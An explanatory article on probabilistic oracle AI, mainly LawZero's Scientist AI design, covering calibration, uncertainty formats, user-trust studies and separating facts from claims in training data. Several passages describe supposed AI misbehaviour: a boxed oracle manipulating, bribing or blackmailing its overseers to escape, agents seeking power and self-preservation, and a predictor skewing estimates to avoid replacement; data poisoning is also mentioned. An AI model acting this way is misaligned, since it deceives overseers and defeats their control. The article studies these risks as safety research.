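# Probabilistic oracle AI: designing question-answering systems that report calibrated uncertainty

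## What a probabilistic oracle is and where the idea comes from

In writing on AI safety, an oracle is an AI system whose only output is answers to questions, leaving people to decide what to do next. It is usually contrasted with an agent, which plans and acts to bring about some goal. A probabilistic oracle answers with a number between 0 and 1, the probability that a given statement is true. If a hospital wants fewer infections, an agent might reorder its supplies and rewrite the staff rota, while a probabilistic oracle would only give the probability that infections fall under a plan somebody else had drawn up.

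Interest in oracles comes largely from worry about agents. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody yet knows how to set an agent's goals to exclude unwanted behaviour, and that almost any goal, even an innocuous one, is likely to lead a capable agent to protect itself and seek power. An oracle seems to offer the intelligence without most of that risk. Whether it does depends on why the system gives its answers, and researchers have dealt with that problem in quite different ways.

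A probability is more useful to a decision-maker than a plain yes or no. Suppose a doctor asks whether a new drug will damage a patient's liver, and the system can only answer yes or no. The natural rule is to answer "yes" when the probability is above 50%, so the system would answer "no" for a risk of 40% and also for a risk of 0.1%. The doctor can't tell these cases apart, though she should treat them differently. If the drug's benefit counts as 1 and liver damage as a loss of 100, the expected loss is 0.1 at the lower risk, so she should prescribe the drug, but 40 at the higher risk, so she should not. Lowering the cut-off to 1% would fix this example, but a patient who will die without the drug needs a different cut-off. Choosing the cut-off requires a judgement about what matters to the patient, and a system that reports a probability leaves that judgement to the people concerned.

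### Evidence, belief and the system's estimate

Probability here means degree of belief, or how strongly the available evidence supports a statement, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). It need not be a frequency. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which presents the most detailed design so far for a probabilistic oracle, gives the example "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030." That day will come only once, but someone who knows Montreal winters can still reasonably put the probability at 20% rather than 90%.

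Bayes' rule fixes how such beliefs should change with evidence. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E),

so a hypothesis gains ground when it made the evidence more likely than its rivals did. Take some invented numbers. A forecaster knows nothing about Montreal except that it rains there on either 10% or 40% of New Year's Days, and she gives each possibility a 50% chance. Before she sees any records, her probability of rain in 2030 is the average of the two, 25%. She then learns that it rained on one particular New Year's Day in the past. The wet hypothesis gave that event a 40% chance and the dry one gave it 10%, a ratio of four to one, so her belief in the wet hypothesis rises from 50% to 80%. Her probability for 2030 becomes 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10%, which is 34%. If she goes on to find records of four dry New Year's Days, the same calculation brings her down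 to about 23%.

The forecaster's initial beliefs are her prior, and her beliefs after seeing the data are her posterior. Bengio and colleagues write P_0 for the prior and P_n for the posterior given a dataset of n records, so the forecaster has moved from a P_0 of 25% to a P_5 of 23%. In their design the competing hypotheses are causal models, programs that describe how some facts about the world produce others, and there are vastly more than two of them. One prior they suggest favours models with short descriptions. The posterior averages over every model the data have not ruled out, weighting each by how probable it is given the data, so there is no need to choose a single model, just as the forecaster never had to choose between her two hypotheses.

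Two further quantities complete the picture. One is the true probability, P*, which depends on how the world really works and which nobody knows. The other is the output of the trained system, the Predictor, written Q. A neural network cannot carry out the full Bayesian calculation over so many models, so Q only approximates P_n. Suppose that the dry hypothesis happens to be correct and that the network comes out a little high:

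| Quantity | What it is | Rain in Montreal, 1 January 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P* | The true probability | 10% |
| P_n | What the prior and the data support | 23% |
| Q | The Predictor's estimate of P_n | 26% |

The gap between Q and P_n is an error of computation, and more training can shrink it. The gap between P_n and P* comes from a lack of data. The forecaster's 23% was the best estimate that five records and an even-handed prior could support, so she would need more weather records, not more computing, to reach 10%.

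LawZero, the Montreal non-profit behind the design, trains its Predictor towards P_n. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor honest if its answers depend on the prior, the kind of model and the data, but not on the effects of giving those answers. A Predictor that is honest in this sense can still be badly wrong. If the data contain almost nothing about a new hazard, P_n may put its probability at 0.1%, and a perfectly trained Predictor will report 0.1%. Bengio and colleagues treat whether P_n reflects the relevant hazards as a separate question, which their theorems do not answer.

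A system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the statements turn out to be true. For example, of all the statements to which it gives 70%, 70% are true. Calibration is a property of many answers, so one wet New Year's Day could not show that 23% was wrong. A calibrated system can also be uninformative. In a city where it rains on a quarter of all days, a system that answers 25% every morning is perfectly calibrated but does not help anyone tell which days will be wet. Correct Bayesian reasoning does not guarantee calibration against the real world either. If the forecaster kept saying 23% for many New Year's Days in the drier climate, it would rain on about 10% of them.

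### Boxing an oracle that already has goals

Early proposals mostly assumed that an oracle would have goals, and looked for ways to use it anyway. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published *Thinking Inside the Box*, a paper on controlling and using an oracle AI. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes a perfect box, one that lets nothing out except answers. Through its answers, a sufficiently skilled system might still bribe or blackmail the people who run it, or pretend to be benevolent. It might also give answers whose side effects lead, much later, to its release.

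They put this into a very small mathematical model. The oracle starts just after being asked a question and can choose among outputs o_1, o_2, … o_n and e. Each of the outputs o_1 to o_n ends the episode. The output e eventually gets the oracle out of its box, and escape carries the highest reward available. Any system intelligent enough to find the reward-maximising choice will therefore produce e, whatever the question.

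The assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. Nobody knows how powerful such systems will become or how easily an answer can manipulate a person, so Armstrong and O'Rourke assume unlimited intelligence and at least one possible output that would manipulate a person, because a design that is safe in the hardest case is also safe in easier ones. Their evidence that such an output might exist is slight. They mention informal games in which one person played the oracle and tried to persuade another, the supervisor, to release it. The oracle players did surprisingly well. The games had no controls and tested only people persuading people, but the results do count against the view that confining an oracle obviously works.

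Because their oracle will pursue reward, the designers limit how it can earn it. One design rewards the oracle only when no human reads its answer, and the other restricts it to a short list of answers that the designers believe harmless. Under either design, the system is still an agent maximising reward, but manipulating people does not earn it more.

### Training an oracle that never forms goals

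In their February 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues propose a more ambitious system, a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. It would consist of a world model, which generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. Both would represent uncertainty explicitly. Bengio and colleagues want the system to speed up the work of human scientists, check the actions that AI agents propose before the agents carry them out, and help researchers build still more capable systems safely. They make their case without equations, and the July 2026 paper supplies the formal version.

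The proposal rests on an account of how language models acquire goals. Today's models first learn by imitating text written by people with drives and purposes. Developers then commonly apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers for their effect on the people judging them. According to Bengio and colleagues, both steps push a model towards outputs that steer the world when they should simply answer the question. This can result in "implicit agency", the paper's term for hidden goal-directed behaviour that the designers did not specify and may not be able to detect in the system's stated answers.

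A system that estimates how dangerous various actions are might give estimates a few points too low whenever an action would make the system less likely to be replaced. Any one of those estimates could pass for an ordinary mistake, but ordinary mistakes would not consistently favour the same outcome. Bengio and colleagues propose that behaviour shows intention when it reliably produces a result that unaimed behaviour would reach only with vanishing probability. A system can predict goals without having them. A Predictor that gives a 95% chance that a fraudster will lie to his next victim has modelled a deceiver, but its forecast is not deceptive.

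If training creates hidden goals by rewarding outputs for their effects, then training should contain no such reward. The 2026 paper calls this requirement consequence-invariance. It contrasts its approach with earlier oracle research, which tried to contain a fully formed superintelligence. The paper instead proposes training the system inside the box, so that preferences are very unlikely to develop.

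Armstrong and O'Rourke's designs don't require the oracle to be trustworthy, so they would still be useful if training went wrong. However, they tightly limit what one can ask or what the oracle can reply. A Predictor without goals could take open-ended questions on almost any subject, but its safety would depend entirely on the training having worked. The 2026 paper proves a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, though the proof relies heavily on assumptions about the training. If the Predictor did end up with a hidden goal, it would be the kind of manipulative oracle described in 2017.

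LawZero explains its strategy by taking agency apart. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview, give it three components, each a matter of degree:

- Affordances are the actions open to a system. A set of scales can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and execute code.
- Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer some outcomes to others and to favour behaviour that leads to them. A chess engine has it, because it favours winning over losing.
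- Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and to reason with it.

The Scientist AI limits affordances and goals while pursuing intelligence. Fornasiere and colleagues reason that removing any one of the three removes much of the danger, since an intelligent system with no affordances cannot affect the world, and one with no goals has no reason to push it in any particular direction. They define a goal as something that breaks a tie between outcomes when all else is equal. By this definition, an ordinary classifier trained to fit its observations has no goal, but it would have a preference if its designers gave one class double weight. A language model that has only learned the statistics of text also has no goal, though instruction tuning, reinforcement learning or the software around it can easily give it one.

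The limit on an oracle's goals has to contribute more to safety than the limit on its affordances, because its answers are themselves an affordance, as Armstrong and O'Rourke's model shows. Nobody can reduce that affordance to zero without making the oracle useless, and it grows as people rely more on the answers. A low score on affordances therefore helps less than it seems to, at least for a system that governments or laboratories consult on important decisions.

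Because it has no goals, the system also would not try to reduce its own uncertainty. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine two theories that fit all past observations equally well. A human scientist would want an experiment to decide between them, but the Scientist AI would only average their predictions, as the rain forecaster did.

The design has three stages. LawZero would first rewrite its raw data so that each record states either an observed fact or that a source made a claim, a step it calls contextualization. It would then train the Predictor on those records until its output is close to P_n for any statement in any context. A companion model, the Explainer, can suggest intermediate statements that help with a hard question, as a proof sketch helps with a conjecture, and the Predictor assigns probabilities to those as well. At deployment, ordinary code that people can inspect, called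 the scaffold, determines what happens to the answer. It can query the Predictor on whether releasing the answer would raise the chance of a specified harm, and withhold the answer if so. A Predictor used this way is called a guardrail. The scaffold may also call on other AI systems, including untrusted agents, so the overall system can be an agent even though the Predictor has no goals.

### LawZero and the state of the project

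Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and the founder of the Quebec AI institute Mila, launched LawZero in June 2025. Mila incubated the organisation, and according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, it chose a non-profit structure to insulate itself from market and government pressure. Donors reportedly provided 30 million US dollars in initial funding, according to the Canadian business outlet The Logic. That August, LawZero (2025) announced a Gates Foundation grant for work on safety benchmarks and algorithms.

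A year later, on 16 September 2026, Canada and Germany announced much more funding for the project, up to 300 million Canadian dollars, at the ALL IN conference in Montreal (LawZero, 2026). The Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* divides the money into 150 million Canadian dollars from Canada and 100 million euros, or more than 160 million Canadian dollars, from Germany. Those shares add up to slightly more than 300 million, so the split is probably approximate. LawZero plans to spend the money on a larger research team, an office in Berlin, and computing infrastructure in Canada that it will build with Hypertec and 5C.

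The funding has come before much evidence that the approach works. In the same release, Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, describes in the present tense a system that "works purely on the basis of facts", but Bengio and colleagues report no trained Predictor in their July 2026 paper. They specify contextualization as a list of requirements, without a finished algorithm, and leave empirical tests of its quality and of the Predictor's caution to future work. They do not want to start the Predictor from an existing language model, although they accept that such experiments could provide evidence about the approach. In their undated overview, Fornasiere and colleagues describe the work as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scale. In its September release, LawZero announces no trained Predictor and describes Scientist AI as still in development.

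## Choosing the form of the answer and telling readers what it means

The simplest form of answer is a single probability. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user enters "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the system returns 0.05. Readers can use such a number directly in a calculation like the doctor's, and anyone can later compare many such answers with what happened. But very different states of knowledge can produce the same number.

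### What one number leaves out

Three statements can all deserve a probability of 50% for different reasons. The first is that a fair coin will land heads tomorrow. The second is that a trick coin, drawn from a bag in which half the coins have two heads and half have two tails, will land heads tomorrow. The third is that the digit of π at some position nobody has computed is even. The uncertainty about the fair coin comes from chance in the world, and no amount of study today will reduce it. The uncertainty about the trick coin comes from missing data, and looking at the coin would remove it. The digit of π follows from the definition of π, so the uncertainty about it comes only from not having done the computation.

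In the design's notation, P_n is 50% for both coins. For the digit, P_n is already 0 or 1, and only the Predictor's estimate Q is 50%. Bengio and colleagues attribute this last kind of uncertainty to limited computation, but leave measuring it to future work.

The source of the doubt matters to anyone deciding whether to act now, gather evidence or run a longer calculation. It also changes the answers to related questions. The probability of two heads in a row is 25% with the fair coin and 50% with the trick coin. A user could tell the coins apart by asking for the probability of heads on the second toss given heads on the first, which is 50% for the fair coin and 100% for the trick coin. The Predictor accepts a context with each statement, so the scaffold could submit follow-up questions like this automatically.

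Most real answers mix these sources. The rain forecaster's 23% was a weighted average of the chances of rain under two hypotheses. After her five records, she gave about 56% to the dry hypothesis, under which it rains on 10% of New Year's Days, and 44% to the wet one, under which it rains on 40%. If she reported both hypotheses with their weights, her readers would know that better records could move the figure towards 10% or 40%, but would still leave them uncertain whether it will rain.

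### True, False or Unknown

A system can also sort statements into True, False and Unknown. Bengio and colleagues call this a confidence classifier. It returns True if a statement's probability is above an upper threshold, say 95%, False if it is below a lower one, say 5%, and Unknown otherwise. This suits a reader who only wants to know whether a claim is safe to rely on, and the system can answer Unknown instead of guessing.

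One of the paper's accuracy results concerns this form. If Q gets ever closer to P_n during training on the questions people actually ask, then cases where Q is nearly certain and P_n is not become vanishingly rare. At one setting of the definition, a failure means that Q is above 95% while P_n is below 90%, or that Q is below 5% while P_n is above 10%. Every such failure requires a gap of more than five percentage points, so failures become rare if large gaps do. The proof is short because the assumption that Q approaches P_n already implies most of the result. The assumption still allows occasional confident mistakes on unusual questions.

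For the doctor, though, the verdicts have the same weakness as a plain yes or no. If the system answers "False" whenever the probability is below 5%, that answer covers both a 0.1% risk of liver damage, at which she should prescribe the drug, and a 4% risk, at which she should not.

### An interval, and the margin behind it

An interval such as "between 25% and 35%" keeps more of the information, but readers need to know what quantity it bounds. In the LawZero design, that quantity is the posterior, P_n. Once the prior and the dataset are fixed, P_n has a definite value for every question, even if nobody has the computing power to find it. "The posterior probability of y is below 0.35" is therefore a mathematical claim that is either true or false, and Bengio and colleagues propose to give such claims to the Predictor like any others. This works even when y concerns something nobody can observe,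 such as a person's intentions.

Suppose the Predictor gives 8% to the statement that the posterior is below 0.25, and 95% to the statement that it is below 0.35. If the two answers are consistent, there is an 87% probability that the posterior lies between those bounds. The remaining 13% reflects unfinished computation, since the data are fixed. The paper describes a neural network's quick answers as potentially incoherent, so consistency is not guaranteed. The approach is also somewhat circular, because a network that is overconfident about y may be just as overconfident about the posterior of y.

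The paper's second route starts from a known limit, δ, on the Predictor's error. If Q is within δ of P_n, then P_n must lie between Q − δ and Q + δ. With a δ of 0.05, an estimate of 0.30 supports only the claim that the posterior is between 0.25 and 0.35. A hospital that will perform a procedure only if the risk is below 0.33 can't rely on that estimate, because the posterior might be 0.34. It could rely on an estimate of 0.27, or on an estimate of 0.30 from a better-trained Predictor with a δ of 0.02, because in either case the posterior could be at most 0.32.

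All of this depends on knowing δ, and the paper gives no method for finding it. In a toy problem, researchers can calculate P_n exactly and compare it with the Predictor's estimate. They can't do this for realistic questions, which is why they need a Predictor, so they would have to use a margin measured on toy problems. The formal rule also allows a small probability that the error exceeds δ, so some intervals will not contain the posterior.

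Readers could easily mistake such an interval for a range that contains the true probability. In the Montreal example, a margin of five points around the Predictor's 26% gives an interval from 21% to 31%. This interval contains the posterior of 23%, as guaranteed, but the true probability, 10%, is well below it.

### Sets of answers and sets of probabilities

Some questions have several possible answers. If a doctor asks which of five bacteria caused an infection, the system could return a short list with a guarantee that such lists include the right one at least 90% of the time. Conformal prediction, a method that Vladimir Vovk and others developed, produces these lists from almost any predictor.

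The simplest version uses past cases with known answers, for example 99 of them. Each case's score is 1 minus the probability that the system gave to the bacterium responsible, so a higher score means a worse prediction. The cutoff is the 90th-lowest score. If that is 0.85, the list for a new patient includes every bacterium with a score of 0.85 or less, which means a probability of at least 15%. If the system gives the five bacteria 50%, 30%, 12%, 5% and 3%, the list contains the first two.

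The guarantee assumes that the new patient resembles the old ones, in the sense that any ordering of the 100 cases was equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and whenever it is, the true cause is on the list. The guarantee holds even if the system's probabilities are bad, but the lists will be longer.

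For a true-or-false statement, a list containing both answers amounts to "Unknown", so the method also offers a principled way to set a confidence classifier's thresholds. But the 90% is an average over cases, so the lists might contain the actual cause for 97% of common infections and only half of the rare ones. The guarantee also stops holding when a new strain arrives and the patients no longer resemble the old ones, and it doesn't cover claims whose truth is never discovered. An oracle would face many such questions, because people would want to ask it about hazards that have no track record.

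A set of probabilities addresses a different weakness, the choice of prior. The forecaster started from equal weights, but someone else might have given the wet hypothesis 20% or 80%. With the same five records, those priors lead to answers of about 15% and 33%. Reporting the whole range shows how much the answer depends on the prior. Unlike the margin around Q, this range shrinks with more data but not with more computing.

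The LawZero design uses a single prior, so it would report only the 23%. There is a case for that. Somebody has to decide which priors belong in the set, and a generous enough choice makes the range useless. A decision-maker whose cut-off falls inside the range also needs some further rule, such as planning for the worst value, and a rule like that can be very cautious. Still, a user who sees 23% has no way of telling whether a slightly different prior would have given 22% or 15%. (Several probabilities can also be defensible for another reason, when announcing the answer changes the outcome.)

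### No answer

The last option is to release nothing. In the LawZero design, the scaffold does this by replacing the Predictor's number with the symbol "noprediction". In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps will produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance of success at 55%, and the scaffold withholds the figure because releasing it would be too dangerous.

This silence differs from "Unknown" because the system had an informative estimate and withheld it. Yet Bengio and colleagues also recommend abstention when the Predictor's error may be large or when the meaning of a statement is poorly tied to the data, and their notation has only one symbol for all these cases. A user who receives it can't tell whether to look for more evidence, rephrase the question or drop the matter. A short reason would help in the harmless cases, but in the dangerous ones it might itself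 reveal sensitive information.

### When the question has two meanings

Suppose someone asks for the probability that a new drug "works against migraine". She might mean that it beats a placebo, which has a probability of 0.9. She might mean that it stops attacks altogether in most patients, which has a probability of 0.1. If the wording and context give 80% weight to the weaker reading and 20% to the stronger one, the answer is

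0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

Bengio and colleagues require the Predictor to express any remaining ambiguity in a question as uncertainty in its answer, rather than choose one reading and answer it confidently. This makes sense as a safety measure, especially for a vague word like "harm", where a confident misreading could let something dangerous through.

For the person who asked, 0.74 is close to useless on its own. The probability is 0.9 if she meant the weaker claim and 0.1 if she meant the stronger one. She can't work this out from the average alone, because a clear question with mixed evidence could also produce 0.74. The system could find out which claim she meant by asking her, but not from any clinical trial. The natural remedy is for the scaffold to return both readings with their separate probabilities and let her choose.

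### Words and numbers

People who advise governments have long preferred words such as "likely" to numbers. Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst, saw the problem with this in 1951, when an intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". A State Department official asked him what the phrase meant, and Kent put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. He told the story in a 1964 essay that argued for tying each phrase to a numerical range.

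The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines its probability terms numerically, so "likely" means at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. David Budescu and colleagues tested the scale on lay readers in 24 countries and reported in 2014 that readers interpreted the words as probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the numerical range next to the word brought their interpretations closer to the official meaning.

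*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reviews more than half a century of research on verbal expressions of probability. It finds that people attach widely varying numbers to the same expression, even though the typical reading of most expressions is stable across populations. Negative phrasings are less precise than positive ones. The review identifies five expressions with enough agreement for a standard scale: "very likely", "likely", "possible", "unlikely" and "very unlikely". However, an earlier synthesis of 20 studies found that "possible" was the one word on which populations disagreed.

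How reliable confident wording is, and how readers respond to hedges, can also depend on the language. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, prompted three language models to answer exam questions in five languages and to express certainty or doubt in each answer. When GPT-4o used strongly certain wording, it was wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% in Mandarin. It hedged most in Japanese, which matches how Japanese speakers write. But bilingual people deciding whether to rely on an answer were more likely to disregard a hedge in Japanese than the equivalent hedge in English, so the extra hedging may not protect Japanese users. A percentage looks the same in every language, though Rathi and colleagues did not test whether people act on it in the same way.

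People disagree about what a confidence percentage measures. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight users of AI chatbots and showed them answers labelled with one. Some took it as the probability that the answer was correct, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One participant assumed that high confidence meant the system had already double-checked, so she wouldn't need to. Several people switched between readings during the interview. The sample is too small to show how common each reading is, but someone who thinks "85%" means "already verified" will behave very differently from someone who expects such answers to be wrong about one time in seven.

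An oracle can reduce confusion about what a probability refers to by printing the full statement next to the number. "The probability that this drug beats a placebo is 90%" is harder to misread than a prose answer with "90% confident" underneath.

### What people do with stated confidence

A system may have useful information about its own reliability that never reaches the user. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) measured how much of this information is lost. The researchers calculated the confidence of three language models, GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, from the probabilities each model assigned to possible answers. The 301 participants did not see these confidence figures. Each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that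 the answer was right.

To compare the two, Steyvers and colleagues picked one correct and one incorrect answer at random and asked how often the correct one had the higher confidence. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. With the models' ordinary explanations, the results were:

| Model and type of question | The model's own confidence | People reading its explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
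| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short answer | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. In a second experiment, the explanations opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and participants adjusted their estimates accordingly. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses whose wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

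This suggests that people can use an honest signal of confidence, which is encouraging for an oracle. But the matched condition was selected from existing data, and nobody in the study saw a numerical probability. The models are also old. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) finds that newer models are still overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest. A faithful report of a model's confidence would pass those errors on to the reader.

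Participants got better at judging the model's answers, but their own answers did not become more accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, participants with the model's help were right about as often as the model alone (51% and 52% for GPT-3.5). When they overruled a model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Matching the wording to the model's confidence didn't change this. Participants could tell that an answer was doubtful, but they didn't know a better one.

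Later experiments show the same limit. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from a language model, half of them wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or shading on individual words. Accuracy ranged from 62% to 66%, with no significant difference between the groups. Shading the words made people agree with the model more often, 73% of the time compared with 67%. Scoring each step led people to run web searches on about 25% of questions, compared with 34% in the group that saw no scores. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the step-by-step display may have looked clear enough to replace outside checking. They deliberately did not select answers for the quality of the scores, which tended to be overconfident,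 so the experiment does not show how accurate scores would affect people.

In the largest of these experiments, Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 American adults a single screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Each screenshot showed high or low confidence through a label, a bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%) or an assured or cautious phrase. On a five-point scale of perceived accuracy, high-confidence answers averaged 3.77 and low-confidence answers 3.62, and the effect did not vary detectably with the format. The difference would probably have been much larger if people had taken 85% and 30% at face value. Perhaps they had little reason to, with only one screenshot and nothing at stake. The same team separately surveyed 1,000 users, and 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health advice, but asking the chatbot for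 a confidence rating was among the least common ways of checking an answer.

When participants learned whether the answer was right, trust fell by an average of 0.57 points among those who had seen a high-confidence signal and by 0.41 among those who had seen a low-confidence one. Warren and colleagues conclude that conservative confidence signals may be preferable, but they are a bad idea for an oracle. A calibrated system is wrong on 15% of the statements to which it assigns a probability of 85%. If its developers lower those probabilities to avoid angering users, the system is no longer calibrated. It is better to leave the estimates alone and require a higher probability before acting.

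Earlier studies disagree about whether expressing doubt helps. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites experiments in which reliable expressions of uncertainty improved people's accuracy and trust, and *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) cites one in which "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to accept wrong answers. However, *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which hedging lowered acceptance in general without improving accuracy. In another experiment it describes, confidence scores steered people towards the system's better recommendations but did not improve their decisions, because people struggled with the same cases as the system. The results may differ partly because of whether the hedges were reliable and whether people had other sources to consult. The 2026 review also reports that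 a system's observed accuracy affects acceptance more than its stated confidence does. If that holds for an oracle, showing users its record on past questions might influence them more than any wording of the current answer.

### What an explanation adds

Along with its final probability, the LawZero system could show the user its reasoning, in the form of the Explainer's intermediate statements and their probabilities. For the migraine question, this might show that the answer depends mostly on one small trial. A pharmacist who knows that the trial's organisers have since withdrawn its results could then correct the estimate, which she couldn't do if the system reported only the 90%.

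Most readers lack that kind of knowledge, and for them an explanation can do harm. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People scored 0.54 on this discrimination with long explanations and 0.57 with replies that gave only the answer and a statement of confidence. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites similar findings from other experiments that explanations can increase reliance without improving joint decisions, and that citations can increase trust even when they support the claim only weakly. Explaining the uncertainty may not help much either. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's confidence in their decisions rose when the system's stated certainty was high, but it was the same whether they saw an explanation of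 the system's uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict or none.

A reader who finds every step of an argument convincing will probably find the conclusion convincing too, even when it is much less likely than any single step. If a conclusion needs five independent steps and each has a probability of 90%, the probability that all five hold is only 59%. The reported probability may also be an average over several chains of reasoning. If three chains give 90%, 70% and 20%, the system reports 60%, and a display that shows only the first chain gives readers an argument for 90% instead.

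Bengio and colleagues expect training to penalise reasoning that looks plausible but does not support its conclusion, because the probabilities of the statements would be inconsistent with one another. The trace would then be a more faithful account of the estimate, but people could still be impressed by its length. The scaffold might therefore do better to show the probability first, with the one or two statements that would change it most, and supply the rest of the trace on request.

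## Preparing the data: separating facts from claims

A language model's probabilities measure how likely some words are to follow others. After "You can see the Great Wall of China from the", a model may give "Moon" a high probability because many people have written that, even though nobody standing on the Moon could see the wall. This is still a good prediction, since the model was trained to predict human text. LawZero contrasts these probabilities with the Predictor's, which should measure how likely a statement is to be true.

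Researchers described this problem well before LawZero existed. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a test of how truthfully models answer questions, introduced the term "imitative falsehoods" for false answers that models learn from people, and warned that making models larger would not be enough to remove them. Training only on true text wouldn't be enough either. In an example from *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), a model trained on true sentences such as "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat" may still assign a reasonable probability to "Leila owns a cat".

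Models also get little help in telling good sources from bad ones. According to *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy, developers train them on text without information about where each document came from. A model can then distinguish sources mainly by superficial features of style.

LawZero wants to separate facts from claims through contextualization, which rewrites the data before training starts. In *A Safety Case for the Scientist AI*, Bengio (2025) called the result "truthified data", which uses one syntax for "X is true" and another for "someone wrote X".

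### Sorting the records

Bengio and colleagues allow two kinds of record. A factual observation gives a directly measured value, the output of an executed computation or a proven statement. A communication act records that a named source uttered something, together with the source, the venue and the date. For a given piece of text, the process would run roughly as follows:

1. The pipeline rewrites the text as statements that are either true or false. "Hello!" is neither, but "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'" is one or the other.
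2. If a statement gives a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven result, the pipeline writes it as a fact.
3. The pipeline writes everything else as a communication act, and notes whether the speaker was making a claim about the world. "Red is the best color" has the grammar of a claim but really expresses a preference.
4. If the speaker was making a claim, the truth of that claim becomes a latent variable, something the system never observes but has to estimate. It has the same syntax as a verified fact, without a known value.

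The paper illustrates this with the Flat Earth Society. "The Earth orbits the Sun" enters the dataset as a fact. The society's claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s² enters as something the society stated in its FAQ in 2025. That record is true whether or not the Earth accelerates upward. Bengio and colleagues expect the claim itself to get a negligible probability because it conflicts with most of the data. Standing on a floor that accelerates at this rate would feel like ordinary gravity, so the conflict isn't obvious at first. But gravity is slightly stronger at the poles than at the equator, and a flat Earth accelerating as a single piece could not produce that difference.

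The attribution changes the Bayesian calculation. If the bare sentence from the FAQ counted as an observation, only causal models in which the Earth accelerates upward would remain. With the attribution, the remaining models only need to explain why the society wrote the sentence.

Bengio and colleagues argue that this rewriting adds information and removes none, so a good Predictor could still do what a language model does. For example, one could predict the next word of a speech by asking the Predictor for the probability of each statement of the form "the speaker's next word was ...". They have not tested whether current training methods preserve this ability.

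### Weighing what people say

A communication act still counts as evidence, because people are usually more likely to assert something if it is true. Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 0.1, and three independent sources assert it. Each source is three times as likely to assert the claim if it is true as if it is false. The prior odds are 1 to 9, and each assertion multiplies them by 3, so the three together raise the odds to 27 to 9, a probability of 0.75.

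Suppose the second and third sources copied the first. They would have repeated the claim whether it was true or not, so their agreement adds no evidence. The odds rise only once, to 3 to 9, and the probability is 0.25.

Often nobody knows whether the sources copied. Suppose each source, working independently, asserts the claim 60% of the time if it is true and 20% if it is false, and that copying and independence seem equally likely at the start. If all three sources assert the claim, the probability that it is true is about 0.30, which is closer to the 0.25 for copying than to the 0.75 for independence. Three matching assertions are much more common when two of the sources copy, so the agreement is evidence of copying.

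Names, venues and dates help the system judge whether sources are independent. Three news sites that print the same sentence on the same morning probably share a press release, while three laboratories that report the same result in different years probably worked independently. The metadata also allow the system to weight sources by their reliability. The Flat Earth Society would presumably publish its FAQ whether or not the Earth was flat, so its claim has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and barely changes the probability.

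Separating facts from claims offers some protection against data poisoning, in which an attacker plants false documents in the training data. A thousand planted pages would show only that somebody published them. But forged names and dates could make the pages look like they came from independent sources, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not rule out attacks on the contextualization process.

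### Why facts should do the explaining

All this assumes that the trained system uses the truth of claims to explain what people write. It could instead learn only patterns of speech, such as what chemists and astrologers tend to write, without representing which of them is right. Bengio and colleagues assume that, with enough data, the causal models that dominate the posterior will typically give facts about the world a central role. They call this assumption factual latent dominance.

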